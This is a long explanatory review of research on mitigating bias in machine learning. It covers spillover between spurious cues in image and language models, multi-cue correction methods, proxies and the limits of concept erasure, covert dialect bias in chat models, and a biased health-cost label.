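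Accuracy gaps alone don't show whether the model is putting more weight on the remaining cue or has lost a helpful one. A developer can measure reliance on a cue directly by changing only that cue in an image and recording how much the model's output changes. The cause matters less to the people affected, because the model makes more mistakes about them either way.

Alavi also tested the theory on neural networks. One network had to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial marks, such as a coloured corner or a border, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. Neutralising a mark that indicated the correct label, while another still indicated the wrong one, lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 percentage points. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. The theory was wrong about groups whose misleading marks had all been neutralised.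 Further fixes should not have affected these groups, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, apparently because the remaining marks had been helping the network classify images in which the animal was hard to recognise.

The effect was smaller in a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images in which only the watermark was misleading. Neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images in which only the background was misleading. This network was pretrained on ImageNet, which probably made it better at recognising the birds themselves. The harm therefore seems to depend heavily on how well a model has learned the core features. The results from UrbanCars and the cat-and-dog images may overstate the harm to a stronger model.

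### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also looked for several cues in ImageNet, which was not built for studying them and had been in use for more than a decade. Many training images in its "carton" class show cardboard boxes with a Chinese watermark across the middle, often giving the name of a carton factory. None of the carton images in the validation set have such a watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified only 48% of those validation images correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

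To test whether the watermark was the reason, the researchers laid a transparent one, with different Chinese characters from those in the training images, over every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models they tested. Three versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web and not on ImageNet, also became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons. The researchers found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a web collection used to train two of those versions.

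Fixes aimed at better-known ImageNet cues can leave a model more reliant on watermarks. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, and separately on images with altered backgrounds. Adding a watermark raised the original model's accuracy on the carton class by 30 points, and raised that of both retrained models by 36. They suggest that the alterations leave watermarks in place or make them stand out more.

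That increase is weak evidence of spillover. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a six-point increase is only three images. Over the whole validation set, the accuracy lost to the watermark rose only from 25.4 to 25.9 points after the texture fix, and it fell to 25.0 after the background fix. The ImageNet results clearly show that a widely studied dataset can contain a strong cue that researchers have missed. The evidence that fixing one cue strengthens another comes mainly from UrbanCars and Alavi's experiments.

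### Spillover in language models

Bias in language models usually takes the form of stereotypes about groups of people. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether reducing a model's stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession affects its stereotypes about the other three. They used ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers applied four techniques. Two used projection, one at the model's second-to-last layer and the other across its last five layers. The third instructed the model in the prompt to avoid the stereotype. The fourth, BiasEdit, trains small networks to adjust some of the model's weights so that it assigns equal probability to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Each technique targeted each dimension in each model, which made 160 interventions. The researchers measured all four dimensions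 after every intervention, giving 640 evaluations.

The measurements came from StereoSet, a collection of short contexts, each with three possible next sentences. After a sentence saying that a neighbour is Hispanic, for example, the stereotypical continuation says that he does not speak English, the anti-stereotypical one says that he went to college and is a teacher, and the unrelated one is about dogs' tails. StereoSet has three scores:

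- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of examples in which the model gives at least one of the two relevant sentences a higher probability than the unrelated one. It measures coherence, and the ideal is 100.
- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The ideal is 50.
- The combined score, called ICAT, rewards a model for doing well on both:

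$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

A perfectly coherent model with no preference scores 100, and a model that always prefers the stereotype scores 0.

The combined score improved significantly on the targeted dimension in 20.6% of the 160 interventions, but worsened significantly on untargeted dimensions in 31.5% of the 480 evaluations. Average scores fell even on some targeted dimensions. Interventions against profession bias lowered the profession score by an average of 3.16 points, and those against race bias lowered the race score by 1.70 points and the profession score by 3.20.

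These figures show that the interventions often did damage, but not that stereotyping increased in 31.5% of cases, because the combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. For example, a model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has a combined score of 72. If its LMS drops to 80 and its SS stays at 60, the combined score falls to 64, even though the model is no more stereotyped. Seven of the ten models lost coherence on average. The combined score also treats an SS of 40 exactly like an SS of 60, so it cannot show whether a model has moved from one stereotype to its opposite.

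The results on the targeted dimensions look better when measured by stereotype score alone. BiasEdit lowered the score in 72.5% of runs, the prompt instruction in 45.0%, the five-layer projection in 42.5% and the one-layer projection in 35.0%. BiasEdit's result may overstate how well it works, because it learned from StereoSet examples. Chand and colleagues also found that many interventions improved the stereotype score on the targeted dimension but worsened it elsewhere. Some of the spillover therefore involved stereotypes, although the 31.5% figure does not measure how much.

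StereoSet has only 78 items about religion, so each one changes the religion score by more than a point. Religion showed both the largest helpful and the largest harmful spillovers, which a sample this small could produce by chance. Critics have also found spelling and grammar mistakes in StereoSet and questioned whether all of its stereotypes are harmful. Its items reflect the stereotypes of modern English-speaking societies. The smaller models in the study generally lost more coherence than the larger ones, so the results may overstate the damage to models with far more than 7 billion parameters.

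Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) also found spillover in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, without using StereoSet. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reduce only gender bias, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They then tested the models for bias on nine attributes with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Half of the questions give enough information to identify the right person, and the rest do not, so their correct answer is always some form of "unknown".

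Overall accuracy improved on most attributes, but separating the two kinds of question showed that accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models when the context was ambiguous. Accuracy on sexual orientation and disability status also fell in some cases. Any answer other than "unknown" counts as an error on an ambiguous question, so the models were guessing more often about people's appearance. Accuracy alone does not show whether those guesses followed stereotypes.

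Studies of older kinds of model also found that reducing one bias can increase another. Paraschou and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which methods that improved fairness on one attribute reduced it on others in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in as many as 88.3%. They also cite Dang and colleagues, who found that the increase in other disparities depended on the method and, above all, on how the attributes were correlated. This broadly agrees with Khani and Liang's formula, in which one feature affects another only if the two are related in the training data.

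### Removing several biases at once

If fixing cues one at a time causes the problem, the natural solution is to fix them together. Researchers have been slow to do this. Delzer and Bender compared correction methods in 2026 using one spurious cue at a time, though they acknowledged that several can be active at once. Several recent methods handle more than one cue, and they differ mainly in what information the developer must provide.

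Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble, in which the developer supplies one way of altering the images for each known cue, such as swapping the background or adding a watermark. Training on all the altered images together can increase reliance on some cues, because an alteration that weakens one cue may make another more prominent. The method therefore trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration, plus one for unaltered images, all using the same internal features. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image most resembles, and the model gives more weight to the matching final layer.

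On UrbanCars, this reduced the background gap from 15.3 points to 2.1, the object gap from 11.2 to 2.7 and the gap when both cues were misleading from 69.2 to 5.9. Average accuracy fell by less than a point. On ImageNet, with alterations for watermark, texture and background, the loss of accuracy caused by the watermark fell from 25.4 points to 6.2, but the gap on images with altered textures fell only from 69.4 to 61.0. The method needs no cue labels on individual images, but the developer has to know the number and kind of cues and how to alter each one.

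In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) present GMBM, a method that needs more information because every training image must be labelled for every cue. GMBM trains a separate network to recognise each cue, then adjusts the main network so that its decisions respond less to those cues. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour and background colour were both spurious cues. When the colours matched the digit in 99% of training images, ordinary training reached 25.5% accuracy on test images without that bias, and GMBM reached 74.6%.

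Dwivedi and colleagues also trained a model to recognise gender in CelebA photographs, with lipstick and heavy make-up as the spurious cues. Accuracy on photographs that went against the make-up pattern rose from 84.7% to 92.0%, but their measure of how much the model exaggerates the links between gender and these attributes fell only from 0.37 to 0.35. They take this as a sign that the model still partly entangles gender with make-up. A method may therefore fail to separate spurious cues from the task even when every cue is labelled.

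Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, try to remove bias without needing the developer to identify it first. Their method is unrelated to the weight-editing technique of the same name that Chand and colleagues tested on language models. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, lists keywords for each training image. The method then looks for the keyword that is most informative about the label, and an image editor creates counterexamples, for instance by turning a young woman into a young man. The classifier trains on the original and edited images together.

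In a test with two biases, smiling people in the training photographs were mostly young women, and people who were not smiling were mostly older men. BiasEdit identified both gender and age as biases and raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 63.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on images like those in training. The researchers took the top two keywords for each class because they had built in two biases, but a developer with ordinary data would not know how many biases to look for. The method also treats a strong link to the label as evidence of bias, although a core feature can be strongly linked to the label too.

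In Alavi's method, PEEL, the developer provides a list of possible edits. PEEL applies each edit and measures how much the model's output changes, compared with irrelevant changes such as flipping the image. It then retrains the model on images in which the cues that affected the output vary at random. On UrbanCars, PEEL reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy with exact edits, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training, 80.5% for group DRO and 86.9% for DFR. Exact edits were possible because the images are assembled from separate layers.

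A version of PEEL that proposed its own edits and made them with an image generator had a worst-group accuracy of 72.0% on UrbanCars. Many of the generated edits did not work, and in Alavi's checks only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background. On CelebA, this version did slightly worse than ordinary training.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Test | Ordinary training | With the method |
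|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Layer Ensemble | The kinds of cue and a way to alter each | UrbanCars, gap when both cues mislead | 69.2 points | 5.9 points |
| GMBM | A label for every cue on every training image | Coloured digits, accuracy without the bias | 25.5% | 74.6% |
| BiasEdit for images | The number of biases to correct | CelebA with two biases, worst-group accuracy | 46.9% | 63.4% |
| PEEL with exact edits | A list of possible edits | UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | 20.0% | 94.1% |
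| PEEL with generated edits | No list of cues | UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | 20.0% | 72.0% |

The tests differ, so we can't use the rows to rank the methods. But the two PEEL rows use the same test, so the difference between them shows how much the quality of the edits matters.

Edits meant to remove a bias can do harm if they accidentally change the object that the model is supposed to recognise, because the image keeps a label that is now wrong. In the watermarked version of Waterbirds, Alavi neutralised only the background and let 5% of the edits replace the bird with one of the other class. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The errors made the bird a less reliable cue during training, while the watermark still predicted the label. Neutralising both the background and the watermark made the model less sensitive to such errors.

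No method in the table protects against cues that it isn't given and doesn't detect. Alavi gave the cat-and-dog network eight artificial cues and neutralised four of them exactly. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where the only misleading cues were among the other four. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and improved in none.

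## Group information that survives its removal

In the experiments above, fixes did harm through cues the developer had not addressed. A fix can also fall short on the attribute it targets, because proxies carry much of the same information. A person's hobby, school or writing style can reveal something about their sex or race, even when the file doesn't state it.

### How a proxy restores a deleted attribute

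Suppose an employer has records of 100 women and 100 men who applied for a job. Managers hired 40% of the women and 80% of the men. Membership of a netball club appears on the résumés of 40% of the women and 10% of the men, but the managers ignored it.

| | Women | Men | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the item | 40, of whom 16 hired | 10, of whom 8 hired | 48% |
| Without the item | 60, of whom 24 hired | 90, of whom 72 hired | 64% |

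The employer deletes sex from the records and trains a model to predict whom the managers hired. The item now predicts rejection, because most people who list it are women. If the model picks the more likely outcome for each applicant, it rejects everyone with the item and accepts everyone without it. It therefore accepts 60% of women and 90% of men, so a woman's chance of acceptance is still only two-thirds of a man's. Deleting sex did narrow the gap, since a model that could see sex would, by the same rule, have accepted every man and no women.

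Weak proxies reveal more in combination than they do individually. Someone who lists this item has an 80% chance of being a woman. If résumés contained three such items, each listed by the same shares of women and men as the first and independent of the others within each sex, someone who listed all three would have a more than 98% chance of being a woman. A developer who looks for a single feature that reveals sex may find nothing alarming, while the model combines dozens of weak ones.

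Switching an applicant's recorded sex can't reveal bias in a model that never receives that field, because the decision will stay the same. The developer has to compare acceptance rates between men and women, or add and remove the item that indicates sex and see whether the decision changes.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project. A team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 the company had realised that their ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the captain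 of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral, but the sources told Reuters that the programs might still sort candidates in other ways that could prove discriminatory. The tool also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company had abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out further discrimination.

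The story shows that Amazon took the danger of proxies seriously, but it does not measure how much the ratings of men and women still differed after the edit. According to the version of the report in Arab News (2018), the technology was also returning results almost at random, so bias was not the only problem.

Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, trained models to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They then replaced every first name with "Camille", made all the pronouns the same gender, and retrained the models. The original models recognised female physicians more often than male ones, and that gap grew after the edit, while the gap in favour of men among surgeons shrank. Since the edited biographies all had the same name and pronouns, the gap among physicians must have come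 from the rest of the text.

### Why debiased words keep their neighbours

When words are deleted, a model can still use substitutes in the text. Editing the model's internal representation might seem more thorough, and the projection method of Bolukbasi and colleagues is a good test case because it removes the gender direction exactly. The full procedure, called hard debiasing, then adjusts dozens of gendered pairs, such as "she" and "he", so that each neutral word is equally close to both words in a pair.

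Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, pointed out that neutral words barely move relative to one another when this happens. If $u$ and $w$ are vectors of length one for two neutral words, and $v$ is the gender direction, the similarity of the words is

$$u \cdot w = u_{\perp} \cdot w_{\perp} + (u \cdot v)(w \cdot v)$$

where $u_{\perp}$ and $w_{\perp}$ are what remains of each vector without its gender component. Hard debiasing deletes only the last term, which is usually tiny. In one set of English embeddings, the gender component is 0.06 for "manager" and −0.10 for "nurse", according to Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*. The deleted term for that pair is therefore about −0.006, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but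 it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg measured how much gender information these neighbourhoods preserve. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias in the original embeddings and the 500 with the strongest female bias, and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested whether it could predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others from their debiased vectors. Finally, they counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours originally had a male bias, and correlated this count with the word's own original bias. They repeated all three tests on GN-GloVe, a method that trains new embeddings and is designed to confine gender information to a single coordinate, which the developer can then drop.

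| Test | Original embeddings | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. Women's names also remained more closely associated with family and the arts, and men's with careers, mathematics and science, though the science result was only just significant after hard debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier built on such vectors could learn to favor men based on stereotyped words while being "oblivious" to gender.

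The cluster and classifier tests use the most strongly gendered words, so they overstate how much gender information an average word carries. Some of that information is also part of what the words mean. The female list includes "bra" and "breastfeeding", and an embedding that didn't connect those words with women would be worse.

Grammatical gender avoids this difficulty because it is mostly arbitrary. In Italian, *gita* (trip) is feminine and *viaggio* (journey) is masculine. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg found that pairs of Italian nouns with the same gender were more similar than mixed pairs by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.009 for the same pairs in English. Hard debiasing reduced every noun's gender component to zero, but the Italian difference fell only to 0.049. Training new embeddings on text whose context words no longer showed gender worked much better, but it was hard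 to get right because the software that removed the gendered endings missed some common words, which still revealed the nouns' gender.

### What concept erasure guarantees

Later methods choose more carefully what to remove. Concept erasure edits a model's internal representations so that a specified kind of predictor can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them. The guarantee covers only that kind of predictor, so other kinds may still recover the attribute.

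The clearest guarantee comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It covers linear predictors, which use only a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Belrose and colleagues proved that two conditions are equivalent:

- Every group has the same average representation.
- No linear predictor of the group does better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. The convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, which developers normally use to train classifiers.

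The proof that equal averages are enough takes one line. If $X$ is the representation, $Z$ the group, and $W$ and $b$ the predictor's weights, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(b + WX,\, Z)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z],\, Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X],\, Z)\big]$$

The inequality holds because, with a convex loss, replacing each person by the average of their group cannot increase the expected loss. The equality holds because the groups have the same average. The last expression is the loss of a constant predictor, which gives everyone the same answer, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant one.

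LEACE meets the condition while changing the data as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, projects out the directions in which the group averages differ, then undoes the rescaling.

Equal averages leave plenty of room for other differences. Suppose the representation is one number per person, $x$, and the two groups are equally large. In group 0, half the people are at +1 and half at −1, while everyone in group 1 is at 0. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds. A linear predictor $a + bx$ of the group number has an average squared error of

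$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a^2 + b^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - a)^2$$

Any $b$ other than zero makes this larger, so the best linear predictor ignores $x$ and answers ½ for everyone. But $1 - x^2$ gives the right group for everyone. Even a linear score can reveal some group information when combined with a cut-off. The rule "guess group 0 if $x$ is above ½" is right for everyone in group 1 and half of group 0, or 75% of people. The theorem does not rule this out, because the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

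Real representations behave similarly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of CelebA photographs, erasing one attribute at a time. It measured leakage as the probability that a predictor ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear predictor scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure, as the theorem requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90, so a developer who tested only with linear predictors would have wrongly concluded that the attribute was gone.

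### Equal on average, different within each diagnosis

He and colleagues also found a problem that concerns linear predictors themselves. They studied a hospital that wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

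After LEACE, the representation still revealed the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An attacker who knew the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it scored 0.77. Two common checks missed this. A linear predictor of the tube scored 0.5 on the data used for the erasure. The strongest attack on new images scored 0.80, below the 0.89 possible from the diagnosis alone, so the representation appeared to add nothing.

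This conflict is provably unavoidable for linear predictors whenever the task and the attribute are associated. A useful score for collapsed lungs is higher, on average, for images with a tube, because far more of those patients have a collapsed lung. Erasure forces the average to be the same for images with and without a tube. The score can then stay informative only if it differs between patients with the same diagnosis depending on whether they have a tube.

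Erasure reduced accuracy more for patients with tubes than for those without. A linear model's score for separating treated collapsed lungs from images showing neither condition fell from 0.95 to 0.61, while its score for untreated collapsed lungs fell from 0.89 to 0.81. An alternative that equalised the averages only within each diagnosis restored most of the lost accuracy without leaking more about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Another published method, which subtracts the overall difference between groups, made the tube easier to detect within a diagnosis than it had been in the unedited data.

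This evidence comes from one pair of medical attributes in a privacy study. In the CelebA photographs, where most attributes were only weakly related, the harm to linear models was small. But in hiring data, sex and occupation are often strongly associated, as the medical attributes were in the X-rays.

### Erasing nonlinear traces

Methods that guard against nonlinear predictors try to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute, so that no predictor can recover it. This usually removes useful information too. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found that removing even a few dimensions makes an attribute much harder to recover, but that strong erasure often requires removing a large part of the representation.

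In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tracked how much task accuracy was lost as they removed group information step by step. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly trains a network to reduce a measure of dependence between the representation and the group, which reaches zero only when the two are fully independent. After each round, it rearranges the representation so that task information is easier to keep. In their comparisons, the best earlier methods still let nonlinear predictors identify the group 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator brought this close to chance, but often lowered accuracy on the task. The loss was smaller for representations from more capable language models, which suggests that part of it comes from how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not only from how the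 two are linked in the world. The loss was larger when the sample was skewed, for instance when 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African American English.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a newer method that loses less of the information it is meant to keep. One network compresses the representation, and another rebuilds the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the compressed version does not need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any remaining dependence on gender. The paper tests the method on biographies, with profession as the information to keep.

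| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

For BERT, 56% is roughly the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. The LLaMA result looks best on profession, but more gender information remains.

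Simai and colleagues prove that the compressed version keeps everything except the attribute if the rebuilding is perfect, the compressed version is completely independent of the attribute, and the rest of the original content was unrelated to the attribute. The last assumption is false for biographies, since some professions are mostly female and others mostly male. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption did little damage. The researchers still describe erasure as "not a fairness guarantee" and warn that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

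### Language models that pass direct questions

Developers of chat models usually reduce bias by training on human feedback, which changes how a model answers questions about a group. A model can learn to answer these questions well and still react to proxies for group membership.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), using a method borrowed from sociolinguistics. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or Standardized American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writer was like. In one version, they paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" with "I am so happy when I wake up". A second version used unrelated tweets in each dialect, which is closer to how people write.

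When the prompt named African Americans, the two models trained on human feedback, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, linked them only with positive adjectives. When the prompts differed only in dialect, these models' strongest associations with African American English were all negative. All the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a single text by the defendant, the models convicted the defendant in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standardized American English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively.

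Real trials do not work this way, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts, but the comparison shows that dialect alone changed the outcome. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the effect.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models openly linked with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of those they linked with the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. This compares only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

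Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast using names and group labels in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. GPT-4 did well on existing tests of bias, and correctly declined to choose a person on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas. In their version, a model has to assign each word in a list to one of two groups. In one prompt, quoted in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), the model has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each of a series of words such as "home", "wedding" and "management".

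A second test asked the model to make decisions. For instance, the model wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, then said which one should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. Across eight models and 21 stereotypes, both tests found significant bias for 19 stereotypes. In one word-association example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". The biases in decisions were weaker than those in word association. Both tests push the model to divide things between two people or groups, which a real user may never ask for, so they are better at showing that an association exists than at showing how often it does harm.

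The word association result also appears in somewhat newer models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, published in 2026, applied the test in medical settings. Over 12,000 trials, the average bias score was 0.38, where zero means no bias. The average was 0.45 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.22 for a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Race scored highest of any category, at 0.61. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither this study nor the dialect experiments show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

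Hiding group information from a model may even contribute to its bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that training models to behave well increases implicit bias by making them less aware of race. On this account, a model that does not detect that race is involved may fail to apply what it has learned about avoiding stereotypes.

### Information that is present and information that is used

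A classifier that recovers gender from a representation shows that the information is there. But researchers trained the classifier to find that information, and the model itself may not use it to make predictions. Gonen and Goldberg's word vectors are evidence that a later system could pick up gender information, but they do not show that any decision disadvantaged anyone.

As with cues in images, researchers can test whether a model uses group information by changing that information and seeing whether the output changes. The translated tweets change it in the input, by varying the dialect while keeping the meaning the same. Amnesic probing instead erases a concept from the model's representations and measures how the output changes. Nearly any damage to a network makes it perform worse, so this experiment needs a control that erases a random part of the representations of the same size.

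Belrose and colleagues ran this test on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They measured how badly a model predicts text, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| What they erased from every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| Parts of speech, with SAL, a blunter method | 3.24 | 3.16 |

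The random erasure did no measurable harm, so the models rely on parts of speech. The edit in the last row exaggerates that reliance because it is imprecise and also destroys other information. The layer where information is easiest to find is a poor guide to where the model uses it. In BERT, erasing parts of speech did the most damage in layer 11, although linear predictors recovered them best from earlier layers.

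Group information that one classifier does not use is still available to the next. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identified their profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose slightly to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. This happened even though the refitted classifier was linear and no linear predictor could predict gender better than a constant guess across the data used for the erasure. LEACE makes the average representations of men and women equal across all the biographies, but the gap is measured within each profession, where those averages can still differ.

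## Biases that involve no spurious correlation

A model can treat people unfairly even when every feature it uses is relevant to its task. The labels may measure the wrong thing, the data may contain too little information about some people, or the outcome may be more common in one group than in another. In these cases, a developer who looks for a spurious cue may find none, and deleting features can make the unfairness worse.

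### When the label measures the wrong thing

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

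The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients had average costs of $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call such a score calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group.

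But the hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed the same pattern, so the gap did not come only from the way doctors recorded diagnoses. If $R$ is the score, $C$ the cost in the following year, $H$ the number of chronic conditions, and $B$ and $W$ the two groups, then

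$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R, B] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid R, W] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, B] > \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, W]$$

Both statements can be true because the health system spent on average $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination. Suppose that each condition leads to $2,000 of spending in one group and $1,500 in another. A patient with six conditions in the first group and a patient with eight in the second would both have expected costs of $12,000, so they would get the same score. Predicting costs more accurately would not remove that difference in health.

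The paper's abstract says that correcting the problem would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That result comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their labels, again without using race. The table's figures come from these models and describe the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

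| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. This result is a better estimate of what a new label can achieve than the simulation's, because the simulation selected patients using their actual health, which no model knows in advance.

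Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who eventually joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the ones with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer kept the same inputs and training process, so the improvement came without removing any cue.

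Ordinary checks can miss a bad label. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, point out that models for all three labels had similar predictive power, although both cost labels were biased. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that this was not model bias in the conventional sense, because the decisive mistake was to treat cost as need. It adds that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure.

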